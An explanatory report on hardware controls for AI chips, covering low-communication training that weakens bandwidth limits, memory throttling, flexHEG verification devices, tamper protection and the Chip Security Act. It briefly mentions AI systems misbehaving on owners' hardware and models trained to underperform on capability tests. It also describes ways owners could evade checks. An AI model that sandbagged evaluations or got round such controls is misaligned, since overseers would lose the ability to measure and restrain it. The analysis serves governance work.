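Inference, which means running a finished model, slows down much less. If the model fits inside one pod, the only traffic in and out is the users' requests and the model's answers. A pod that generates 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends 0.4 megabytes a second. That is 0.04% of a limit of 1 gigabyte a second, so the hospital's chatbot would run normally. A model too big for one pod would slow down, and so would a scientific simulation that needs several pods.

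The same property makes a fixed set useless against someone who already has a dangerous model. If the company in Beijing wanted to run thousands of copies of a finished model to search for software vulnerabilities, each pod could work on its own.

### Training with less communication

The calculation above assumes that the pods exchange updates after every step, but they can do so less often. In a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, each pod trains alone for H steps. The pods then average the changes in their weights and use the result to update the model. This divides the total traffic by H, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research.

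If the example's pods exchange updates every 100 steps, they calculate for 400 seconds and then communicate for 140, even with each pod limited to 1 GB per second. The average step takes 5.4 seconds instead of 144, and the whole run takes just over six days instead of 167.

Streaming DiLoCo, a version from 2025, removes most of the remaining delay. It divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. With 20 fragments of 7 GB each, the run would send one every five steps, or 20 seconds, and each would take 7 seconds to send. The averages would arrive about two steps late. Google's researchers found that such short delays made little difference to the model's quality, so the limit of 1 GB per second might hardly slow the run.

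According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, the 2025 work achieved comparable performance with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which they say undermines the main reason for limiting links between chips. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are much smaller than the leading ones, so they do not show that the method works as well at the largest scale.

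Researchers kept improving these methods in 2026. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* lets pods train without waiting for one another. A central synchroniser collects fragments once a minimum number of pods have reported, and gives more weight to pods that have processed more data. Google's team reports performance comparable to standard training on text and image tasks. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, designed for slow consumer-grade connections, lets the copies of the model differ slightly. It reports results that are comparable to DiLoCo's or closely match them, with better tolerance of communication failures.

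Google's team wanted to cope with broken hardware, not to avoid a bandwidth limit. It simulated failures in a cluster of 2.4 million chips, although its physical experiments used only on the order of a thousand. The simulated cluster spent 40% of its time on useful work when organised as a single group, and 86% when divided into 16 independent groups. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to develop training methods that also weaken a limit on links between chips.

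Copies of a model become less alike when they train separately, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) says that communicating less makes the copies combine less well. But it also cites evidence that DiLoCo, which trains copies this way, can match or improve on standard training for the same amount of compute, so a regulator could not count on poor results to deter anyone from using it.

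An attacker may also need to defeat the limit on only a few devices. O'Gara and colleagues point out that those devices could carry averaged updates between pods, whereas some other mechanisms would force the attacker to compromise every chip.

These methods reduce the need for fast links but not for chips. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* says distributed training has "matured rapidly since 2023" and could let separate European data centres act as one, but cannot make up for a lack of chips. Location checks and operating licences apply to each chip, so O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to affect them less. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation.

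### Slowing a chip through its memory

A regulator could also slow the chip itself. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, by a team at Princeton University, gives the most detailed design for this. The team was mainly worried about an AI system misbehaving on a lawful owner's hardware, but the same controls could in principle slow a smuggled chip.

A GPU can calculate only as fast as data reaches its processing cores. Each core has a small, fast store called shared memory. A larger store, the L2 cache, serves all the cores, and main memory holds everything that does not fit in it. The Princeton team tested ten ways of restricting this system on a simulated Nvidia A100 and chose four:

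- L2 size: the chip can place new data in only part of the cache.
- L2 delay: each request waits longer before the cache handles it.
- L2 response rate: the cache sends data back less often.
- Shared memory access: fewer sections of each core's shared memory can respond at the same time.

The team preferred the four memory controls to lowering the chip's clock speed, which slows a wider range of work. Restricting the arithmetic circuits more precisely would mean redesigning the cores, while the memory controls resemble functions that chip designers already use for other purposes.

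### Why reading and writing slow down differently

A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, so the chip does many calculations in parallel and reuses the same data. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The chip fetches the model's weights again for each new token but does relatively little arithmetic with them, so memory is often the bottleneck.

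The table shows the results when the team cut each resource to one eighth of its normal level or, for the L2 delay, made the wait eight times as long. The last column counts flip-flops, small circuits that each store one bit.

| Control | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode | Time to settle at the lower speed | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 cycles | 5,120 |
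| L2 delay | 3% | 80% | Not given | 10,680 |
| L2 response rate | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles | 10,400 |
| Shared memory access | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 cycles | None |

Shrinking the L2 cache cuts prefill speed by 80%, so the work takes five times as long. The data that the cores reuse no longer fits in the cache, and they have to fetch it from main memory. Decode reuses much less data, so it slows down very little. Delaying each request for data slows decode much more than prefill, because during prefill the cores have plenty of other calculations to do while they wait, but during decode they often have none.

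Suppose a chip normally spends one second on prefill and nine on decode to answer a question. Reducing the size of the L2 cache would increase the total time from 10 seconds to about 14, and adding the L2 delay would increase it to about 46. A regulator would need to combine controls to slow both phases.

A busy service also mixes the phases by handling many users' requests together. As the number of tokens in a batch grows, decode behaves more like prefill. In the simulations, the most effective control changed between 512 and 1,024 tokens. Combining controls does not always add much, because a chip that is already waiting for one resource loses little when another becomes scarce. But a few pairs reinforce each other, such as a smaller L2 cache and slower main memory during prefill.

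The cost in circuitry is tiny. The team's headline figure is under about 10,000 flip-flops for each control, which two of the four slightly exceed, on a chip with 54 billion transistors. The response is also fast. At the A100's clock speed of 1.41 gigahertz, 5,000 to 80,000 cycles last about 4 to 57 microseconds. (The paper converts 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, which is too long by a factor of nearly a thousand.)

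The team also ran six other programs, including scientific and graphics work, to test whether the controls would slow them too. Most slowed far less than the language model. The exception was a physics simulation that relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off processing cores, by contrast, slowed almost everything. Six programs are limited evidence, but the results suggest that a data centre could use these controls to throttle language models without badly slowing its other work.

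That would not help the hospital if it were also running a language model. Its chatbot would go through the same prefill and decode phases as a model that writes malicious software, so the controls would slow both.

### From a simulation to a usable limit

The A100 dates from 2020, and Nvidia has since released several faster generations. The Princeton team expects the same general pattern on newer chips because they have similar kinds of memory, but says the exact effects may differ. The team estimated the speed of whole models by adding up simulated times for their main operations, and it tested only inference. Training relies on large batches of similar calculations, so the prefill controls would probably slow it too, but that needs testing.

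The design also leaves open how anyone would detect misuse and who would order the slowdown. The team suggests either a detector on the chip or a signed message from a trusted authority. The detector would have to recognise dangerous work reliably, and the message would not reach a smuggled chip that its new owner had taken offline.

An operating licence would avoid the second problem. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A smuggler with 1,000 such chips would have the computing power of only 10 at full speed, whereas an 80% cut would leave the equivalent of 200. A slowdown mild enough to spare lawful owners during a false alarm may therefore be too mild to make smuggling unprofitable.

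### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried slowing one kind of work on chips it had sold. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying large numbers of gaming graphics cards, which were scarce and expensive. That February, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected signs of Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half, while games ran normally. No law required the limiter, but Nvidia wanted to keep cards available for gamers. It announced a separate range of processors for miners at the same time.

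Within three weeks of the release of Nvidia's limiter on mining speed, the company accidentally released a test version of its own software that removed the limit on some systems. In May 2021 Nvidia announced a revised limiter for newly made cards. By that autumn, independent developers had recovered about 70% of the normal mining speed, and in May 2022 they restored full speed on most of the affected cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which removed most of the reason for a limiter.

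It is hard to tell whether gamers benefited. Graphics cards continued to sell for well above list price throughout 2021, but they might have cost more without the limiter. Prices fell in 2022, when cryptocurrency prices also fell and mining became less profitable.

The limiter shows that a supplier can sell chips that slow one activity without slowing others. Its failure is weaker evidence that a control built into the circuits would fail, because the limiter depended partly on software that Nvidia kept updating. But the people who defeated it were trying to earn a little more from gaming cards, and a company with thousands of smuggled AI chips could afford a much larger effort.

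Ethereum mining was also easier for Nvidia to recognize than dangerous AI would be for a regulator. Miners all ran the same public algorithm repeatedly, so Nvidia knew what to look for, but dangerous AI models use much the same mathematical operations as harmless ones.

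## Checking what a chip is computing

Running or training a large AI model mostly means multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. A chip in Johor does much the same arithmetic when it answers a nurse's question for the Malaysian hospital as when it looks for weaknesses in a bank's software for the company in Beijing. The numbers stand for different things in the two cases, but that doesn't affect how the chip's circuits handle them.

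An inspector could verify a chip's workload more easily by reading the programs, data and model weights, but owners are least willing to show these. A hospital has to protect its patients' records. An AI company's weights are often its most valuable property, and anyone who can read them can copy them.

The problem is worse between rival governments. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that a regulator within one country could rely on cloud providers to check how customers use their chips, but that two rival states may have nobody they would both trust with such access. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, add that detailed inspections could pass technology to a competitor and so speed up the race that an agreement was meant to slow.

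### Five levels of detail

The table runs from the least revealing question about a chip's work to the most revealing.

| Question | What someone measures | What they can infer |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing in total? | Operations, clock cycles or energy, added up over all the chips | The most computation that could have gone into one model |
| How many chips work together? | The number of distinct chips exchanging data | How quickly they could finish one large job |
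| Training or inference? | Patterns in network traffic, memory use and power | Whether the chips were probably changing a model or running a finished one |
| Which model? | A digital fingerprint of the weights and the program | Whether it is a model that somebody has already examined |
| Did the owner follow an agreed rule? | Whatever the rule refers to, possibly including data, weights and test results | Yes or no |

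Answering the later questions requires more access to the owner's work, but the regulator does not necessarily need that access. A trusted device could examine the weights and data and report only that the owner had complied. A regulator might learn less about a company's business from that report than from a minute-by-minute record of power use at the first level.

### Totals and cluster sizes

The total number of operations that chips have performed is most useful for showing what they did not do. If 300 H100s run at full speed for a year, they perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers, so they can't have trained a model that took 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A total of 10^26 is much harder to interpret because it could come from training one very large model, training hundreds of smaller ones, or answering customers' questions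 for a long time.

The record also has to include the precision of the numbers, because the same 300 chips could pass 10^25 operations within the year if they used 8-bit numbers.

A total also covers only the chips that somebody has counted. Rehman argues that the Chip Security Act should require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty. Without these records, an owner could report accurate totals for one data centre and train a forbidden model in another.

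The size of a cluster also indicates how quickly it could train a model. Training a model with 10^25 operations in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s running at 40% of full speed. A cluster of 256 would need just over three years. If each chip signs its messages with its own key, a regulator can count the chips in a cluster without reading what they send one another.

DiLoCo, the training method that needs little communication, makes this count harder to interpret. Sixteen groups of 256 chips might look like separate clusters even though they are training one model and exchange an update every few minutes. The check would have to cover the slow connections between groups as well as the fast ones inside them.

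### Telling training from inference

In the earlier example of pods on a fast network, a pod training a model sent tens of thousands of times as much data as one running a finished model. An observer could easily tell them apart by traffic volume alone.

An owner who wanted to hide training could make the difference much smaller by using DiLoCo or its streaming version. Checks based on power or memory use have a similar weakness, because an owner can run extra calculations to change the pattern. A method that correctly classifies the work of cooperative owners may therefore do badly against an owner who knows how it works.

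Training and inference can overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train models to reason, a model generates many answers and a program adjusts its weights according to how good the answers are. Generating the answers is inference, and it can take up much of the computing time in a training run.

Even a fairly accurate classifier could produce mostly false alarms. If an operator runs 10,000 jobs a month, 10 of them forbidden, and the classifier correctly identifies 99% of each kind, it will flag about 10 forbidden jobs and 100 permitted ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine. Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false alarms as a design goal, which would matter most for a device that stopped the chip whenever it found a problem.

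### Identifying a model

A short calculation can reduce all of a model's weights to a string of digits called a hash. Changing any weight changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. If a device signs the hash of the model loaded on a chip, a regulator can compare it with the hash of a previously tested model.

A hash match is strong evidence that the two models are identical, but a mismatch doesn't show how much they differ. If the hospital's engineers adjusted a tested model slightly so that it understood Malay medical terms, its new hash would differ from the old one as much as an unrelated model's would. The device also has to keep checking after the model loads, because the owner could otherwise replace the model a minute later.

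An auditor can also rerun some of the work. Suppose an operator claims that a particular model answered a million requests, and hands over a sealed record of the requests and answers before the auditor chooses which to check. If a different model answered 1% of them, a random sample of 500 would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one false entry (1 − 0.99^500). Rerunning 500 requests of average length would take 0.05% of the computing used to answer the original million.

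Training allows a similar check because developers regularly save copies of the model. The auditor takes one saved copy, repeats the next steps with the developer's declared data, and compares the result with the next copy. Repeating 20 random stretches of 100 steps adds 2% to the work of a 100,000-step run. If a tenth of the stretches were false, the auditor would find at least one about 88% of the time.

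These calculations assume that the auditor can always recognise a false entry. But different chips can produce slightly different results from the same model, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. The auditor has to allow for these differences, and a developer might be able to hide a small change among them. The auditor also needs the model and the customers' requests, so the owner has to reveal both unless the rerun takes place inside a device that both sides trust.

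### The flexHEG design

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a design for such a device. Petrie and colleagues described it in April 2025 in a series of reports commissioned by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They developed it from a concept by David Dalrymple, a co-author. Their main aim was to let states that do not trust each other check claims about each other's chips without seeing the work itself.

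The design has four parts:

- The *guarantee processor* is a general-purpose processor that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions that go in and out, as well as some of the chip's internal state.
- The *secure enclosure* is a sealed case around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If somebody tries to break in, a separate circuit erases the secret keys, and the device can no longer sign anything. The circuit could also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses.
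- *Encrypted and signed traffic* protects the data that leave the enclosure. Only the intended recipient can read them. The signatures let guarantee processors recognise one another and combine their measurements across any number of chips.
- The *rule set* is an optional part of the guarantee processor's firmware. It determines what the AI chip may do, and the people with authority over it can change it later. That authority might belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states.

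The guarantee processor could keep every device up to date by blocking the chip unless the owner regularly installed new firmware, perhaps every three months. This would work like renewing an operating licence, except that each update could also add new rules.

A device that only reports is easier to secure than one that enforces. Petrie and Aarne say it is enough for a reporting device to show evidence of tampering, because the other side then knows not to trust it. An enforcing device needs more protection because a state could openly abandon an agreement, break open the enclosures and keep using the chips. The enclosure therefore has to disable the chips before anyone can remove the guarantee processor.

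The checker also must not rely on measurements that the owner could falsify. In what Petrie and Aarne call the interlock design, the guarantee processor has direct access to the path that data take to and from the AI chip. They suggest putting the processor in the network interface controller, which connects the chip to others. The processor would not depend on the AI chip's internal workings being trustworthy, and another company might be able to build it without the chip manufacturer's involvement.

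Petrie and Aarne also roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate extra costs of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required the device, and 20% if there were high-level support for it. For a $1 billion data centre, that would be $10 million to $20 million, $50 million and $200 million respectively. Finding the actual overhead would require testing a working device. The design goals also include little extra power use and no significant slowing of the links between chips.

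### A cap on training compute, from agreement to refusal

A limit on the computation that goes into one model is among the simpler rules that Petrie and colleagues propose. It might work like this:

1. Several governments agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^25 operations unless they all approve. They also settle what counts towards the total, such as failed attempts and later retraining.
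2. Engineers turn the rule into firmware. Each government's experts read the code, and the governments sign it. Guarantee processors reject any version without the required signatures.
3. The owner of a data centre installs the firmware before the deadline, because otherwise the chips stop working.
4. The owner starts training a model on 4,096 H100s. Their guarantee processors confirm one another's identities and start a shared count at zero.
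5. The processors add up the operations. At 40% of full speed, the chips perform about 1.4 × 10^23 a day.
6. Whenever the owner saves a copy of the model, the guarantee processors encrypt it and attach the count so far. Only another flexHEG device can open it, so moving the model to a different site does not reset the count.
7. On the 72nd day the count reaches 10^25, and the guarantee processors block any further training of this model. The owner can use the chips for other work or ask the governments for signed permission to continue.

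The flexHEG proposal includes encrypting weights so that only particular devices can decrypt them. One way to use this feature is to attach the count to each saved copy of the weights. Without something like this, the owner could restart the count from zero on the 71st day.

If the governments wanted only verification, the devices would not stop the computation on the 72nd day. If the model had used less than 10^25 operations, they would sign a statement confirming it. Otherwise, they would be unable to sign. Petrie and colleagues point out that such a statement need not reveal the exact total or any other technical detail.

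The simplest way to count the operations in step 5 is to multiply the chips' top speed by the time they spend on the model. This requires only a reliable clock, but it gives an upper bound. In this example, the estimate would reach 10^25 operations after 29 days, when the chips had done only about 40% of that. A more accurate count would let the owner train for the full 71 days, but it would require giving the guarantee processor more detailed information about the work.

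Models from outside the system pose a different problem. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations on ordinary chips, move the weights to flexHEG devices, and perform another 9 × 10^24 there. The record would show only the second half. The rule could treat every imported model as having already reached the cap, but this would also prevent people from adapting freely available models trained with far less computation.

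The same devices could enforce more complicated rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest testing a model's abilities regularly during training and having the devices stop the training if the score gets too high. They warn that a developer could train the model to do badly on the tests. Verifying that nobody had done so would be very difficult without exposing how the developer trained the model.

### What chips can already attest

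In addition to the signing keys and secure boot described earlier, some GPUs offer confidential computing, which encrypts data in hardware and provides limited evidence of how the owner has configured the system. In April 2025, it did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, according to Petrie and colleagues. Any check on a large training run would need multi-GPU support, which Nvidia had suggested its next generation would add.

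Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are also developing software to provide a credible record of how a model was trained. The software runs on a server's central processor, which manages the AI chips, inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can produce evidence of which program is running. This is the quickest approach because it needs no new hardware, but it is only as secure as the processors' existing protections.

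The signed data that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects could help show how heavily a GPU has been used, but would not identify the AI model.

Privacy features can also interfere with checking. Petrie and Aarne consider plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot in the server and having it read the GPU's memory directly, which Nvidia already allows other companies' devices to do. But the current version of confidential computing blocks this access, so Nvidia might have to change it. A skilled owner might also be able to feed the device false readings, because the data pass through several other components before reaching it.

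For existing chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest combining recording software with operating licences. The regulator would issue the next licence only after auditors had received evidence that the chips' recent work complied with the agreement. The regulator would learn of a violation only after it had happened, but would then issue the owner no further licences.

Three features were still design proposals in the 2025 reports: signed totals for training runs on thousands of chips, private tests of a model's abilities, and rules that stop a forbidden job. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules.

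### What a chip cannot judge

Even a perfect flexHEG device could not be used to determine whether a use was harmful. A bank's security team and a criminal group might run the same model, with the same hash, to look for the same weakness in the same program. The device could correctly report the model and the number of operations in both cases. But only the bank owns the software and plans to repair it, and the chip does not hold that information.

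*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a way to govern AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence. One part of the proposed system attests to facts, such as which model ran and how much computing it used. A separate part decides whether the agent caused harm, and people can challenge its findings. The proposal leaves catastrophic and irreversible harm to a fixed safety limit, because a judgement after the event would come too late.

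Many rules that look technical depend on a similar judgement. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a state could reassure its rivals by allowing a powerful civilian model to run only on particular chips in known civilian data centres. The devices could restrict the model to those chips, but somebody would have to establish that the data centres were civilian and stayed that way. Fitting the devices into drones or other weapons would be harder still, because an army could replace the chips when a war began.

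Workload verification could help regulators apply rules that depend on what a chip is used for. The US rule on remote access, for example, exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems. An expert could examine a Chinese retailer's program once and confirm that it only ranks products. If the chips then signed a record of the hash, a short fingerprint of the code, of every program they ran, the regulator could check that the retailer had run nothing else. But each new version of the program would have a different hash, so a retailer that updated its software every week would need a new review every week.

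These checks do not identify the customer either, so a regulator would still need contracts, payments and company registers for that.

### "Workload verification methods" in the Chip Security Act

The text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Rep. Huizenga's office would have required the U.S. Commerce Secretary to study the "feasibility, reliability, and effectiveness" of several techniques, including "workload verification methods". In the copy published by the House Select Committee on China, the techniques also included ways to change how a chip works after someone has acquired it illegally.

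The bill did not define workload verification, so the phrase could have covered anything from a monthly total of operations to a report on every customer's work. The study's purposes were also broad, and included detecting unauthorised use of chips and achieving any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary considered appropriate.

The July 2025 draft removed the item, but the dispute continued. Shortly before the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered the bill in March 2026, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, wrote in DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the latest version raised the possibility of requiring such methods. Either the wording had returned by then or Flynn was referring to an older text.

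Flynn argued that even hinting at a requirement to report customers' tasks to the US government would "exacerbate the privacy and security concerns of potential consumers" in friendly countries. He said Chinese companies would advertise their products as free of tracking, and some governments would choose them over faster American chips. He recommended giving BIS more money and staff instead.

This objection is largely about trust, and Flynn himself calls the concerns of American allies unfounded. But a foreign hospital could still choose another supplier without proof of surveillance. ITI also had some reason to think a study would lead to a requirement, because the bill's May 2025 text directed the Secretary to develop requirements for any suitable mechanism the study identified.

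A study is worthwhile because the methods differ so much in what they expose. A signed statement that a data centre stayed below a computing limit would reveal almost nothing about its customers, while a log of their requests would reveal nearly everything. Without research, officials can't tell whether the less intrusive methods are reliable enough to use. More staff would help BIS investigate shell companies, but wouldn't be enough to let it find out what a chip in Johor had computed.

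The committee approved the bill that month. Citing a press release from the House select committee on China, Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says the bill directed the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer. That description doesn't mention workload verification but is broad enough to include it.

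Huizenga's June 2026 amendment to the defence bill would allow the Secretary to study workload verification but would not require it. The amendment does not contain the phrase "workload verification methods". Its list of subjects for the later study on stronger mechanisms includes only protection against tampering and "any other method" that the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, access or exploitation. When assessing stronger mechanisms, the Secretary would also have to give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

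If the Secretary chose to study it, the amendment would require estimates of its cost, its effect on chips' performance, the new security weaknesses it might create, and how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale. Anyone making a decision about flexHEG would need these estimates. If the June wording became law in December 2026, the first such study would be due by December 2028.

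The amendment treats reporting and enforcement somewhat differently. It does not direct the Secretary to require anything that might hinder a chip's functions. A guarantee processor that stopped a training run at 10^25 operations would probably fall into that category, but one that only signed a total of the operations performed might not.

The final wording was still unknown on 4 December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the defence bill also contained the Chip Security Act, so negotiators could have drawn on either chamber's text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, and her sources said the Act had changed little in the negotiations. The explicit reference to workload verification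 has therefore probably been removed, although only the published text can confirm this.

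## Tampering, uncovered chips and the time needed

A signed record of a chip's work is useful only if nobody has altered the chip that signed it. The operator in Johor keeps its chips in its own building and can take one apart at any time. Chip designers have mostly worked on protecting a chip's user from outsiders, rather than on preventing tampering by the user. O'Gara and colleagues add that much of the research on hardware security concerns small devices such as smart cards, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts.

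The security features of Nvidia's H100 suit cloud customers who share hardware and do not trust one another. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

A hardware bound also does nothing to limit the millions of AI chips already running without one, and suppliers ship more of these chips every week. Its value therefore depends partly on how soon chips with a bound provide most of the world's computing power.

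### Resistance, evidence and response

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection:

- *Tamper resistance* raises the cost of interfering with a device beyond the budgets of some attackers, but not all.
- *Tamper evidence* does not stop an attack, but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply.
- *Tamper response* makes the device act when it detects interference, for example by erasing its secret keys.
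- A *tamper-proof* device would defeat every attacker who matters, whatever they could spend.

Suppose the Johor operator tries to open the sealed case around a chip. A tamper-resistant case might make the job too expensive. A tamper-evident case would open but show permanent damage at the next inspection. A tamper-responsive case would erase the chip's key, so the chip would fail its next location check even if no inspector came.

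Tamper response sounds like the best of these, but it is hard to build for a data centre. The case has to detect an intrusion while letting out a lot of heat. It also has to work when the chip is in a warehouse without power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest backup batteries, or a case whose tiny manufacturing variations generate the key, so that damaging the case destroys the key without electricity. Either way, a sealed case makes repairs harder for an honest owner.

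False alarms are another problem. If each chip had one every ten years on average, an operator with 10,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If the response permanently disabled the chip, the operator would lose a tenth of its hardware every year without doing anything wrong.

Tamper evidence avoids much of this because a false alarm leads to an inspection instead of a dead chip. Inspectors also need to examine only a sample of the chips. If an operator had opened 100 of its 10,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one opened chip. But inspectors need access to the building. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) says tamper evidence may be enough where occasional inspections are possible, and that full tamper-proofing would reduce the need for them.

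### Resellers, firms and states

Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" is a misleading goal because the protection a chip needs depends on who is attacking it. A reseller or other commercial owner who wants to avoid licensing costs will mostly look for weaknesses in software. The signed firmware and secure boot already in high-end chips can in principle counter such attacks.

A well-funded firm or criminal group in a country with weak enforcement could also afford physical attacks on selected chips. Ansari doubts that some proposed protections leave enough room for defences against such attacks. Makers of smart cards and payment terminals have found that protecting circuits as small as the blocks in Petrie's embedded off-switch takes extra area, power and design work. Ansari thinks Petrie's proposal largely leaves these out.

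A state can use specialised laboratories to study a chip in great detail, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for a state to alter thousands of chips one at a time. A hidden change during design or manufacture is the more serious danger, because it would spread to every chip in a production run. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available defences against such changes and found that none was sufficient by itself. O'Gara and colleagues note that the complexity of modern chips makes it harder for an attacker to find a particular security feature, but also harder for a defender to find a hidden change.

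An attacker's resources are only part of the matter. CNAS also considers how much attackers mind getting caught:

| Setting | What attackers will spend | Attitude to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Little | Very keen to avoid it |
| Covertly adversarial | A substantial amount | Still want to avoid it |
| Openly adversarial | A very large amount | Indifferent |

The Johor operator needs Nvidia to sell it chips next year, so it has a strong reason to avoid leaving signs of tampering on this year's chips, but a government that has openly abandoned an agreement doesn't have that reason.

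This is why Ansari prefers tamper evidence to a promise that tampering is impossible. For companies and criminal groups, a bound has to make cheating cost more than compliance. For states, it has to ensure that tampering leaves traces that inspectors or chip records can later reveal. Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries are not diverting nuclear material. The agency cannot remotely disable a country's nuclear plants, but it can find evidence of cheating and report it. Evidence of chip tampering is similarly useful if other governments are prepared to act on it.

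### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy lists twenty mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use computing power, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates each mechanism's technical maturity on a four-point scale. Some have two ratings because a simple version is more mature than a secure one.

| Rating | What it means | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Production systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud billing records; rough power monitoring; workload classifiers for cooperative owners; physical inspection; export controls; cutting off cloud customers |
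| Near-term | Engineers still have work to do, but need no fundamental research | Customer identity checks; software location checks; chip registries; attestation using existing commercial features |
| Needs research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering; proof of how a developer trained a model; flexHEG; off-switches; operating licences enforced by hardware |
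| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training that starts only when several parties sign; bandwidth limits built into chips |

None of the methods in the first row requires a new chip function, but some work only when owners cooperate. Researchers have built classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but Ansari found no systematic test against owners who were trying to disguise the training.

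BIS's November 2026 rule and Nvidia's tracking requirement already make the near-term ratings for customer checks and software location checks look cautious. Neither affects the third row. Ansari notes that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG device or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack.

Ansari separately assesses how well each mechanism suits four situations: regulation within one country, an agreement between two states, a treaty with many members, and voluntary action by industry. A national regulator can do a lot with billing records and identity checks because it has authority over the companies. A treaty needs evidence that rival states can trust, so it depends much more on metering, flexHEG and off-switches, which are among the least mature mechanisms. Ansari advises legislators to fund the missing research and avoid passing laws that assume it has already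 succeeded.

The ratings come from Ansari's own reading of published work, not from a survey of experts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more conservative rating. Chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made progress they have not disclosed.

### Five and a half to eight years

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years of dedicated work to make on-chip controls secure enough. They would spend most of that time on tamper evidence and tamper-proofing. Ansari quotes the same researchers as estimating that the new chips would need about four more years to become widespread enough.

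These add up to five and a half to eight years. If companies began in January 2027, secure chips would start shipping between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Under the slower estimate, research would end at about the same time as the longest deadlines in the June 2026 wording of the Chip Security Act.

Ansari warns that governments may not have much longer than this. They can impose a design on most of the world's advanced chips because so few companies make them, but Ansari expects that leverage to weaken by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones. Although these dates are rough judgements, they suggest that a government could finish the research too late if it waits for a crisis before starting.

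Some controls could be introduced before the most secure version is ready. CNAS proposes starting with firmware updates, then adding tamper evidence, and eventually tamper-proofing in later generations of chips. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on a forecasting blog, tentatively shortens the CNAS timeline by about a year because companies such as Tamper Sec and Earendil are already developing products. The post says it is unclear how the security of these products compares with what CNAS had in mind.

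### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

The time a bound takes to spread depends mainly on how fast the world adds computing power. Suppose the total stock grows by a factor of *g* every year, and from some date every new chip has the bound. If no old chips retire:

uncovered share after *t* years = 1 ÷ *g*^*t*

If the stock of chips doubles every year, it will be 16 times as large after four years, and the old chips will make up about 6% of it.

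Recent growth has been faster than that. The global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. These figures are consistent, because if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate.

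| Years after coverage starts | Uncovered share, *g* = 2 | Uncovered share, *g* = 2.6 | Uncovered share, *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 11% |
| 3 | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | 6% | 2% | 1% |

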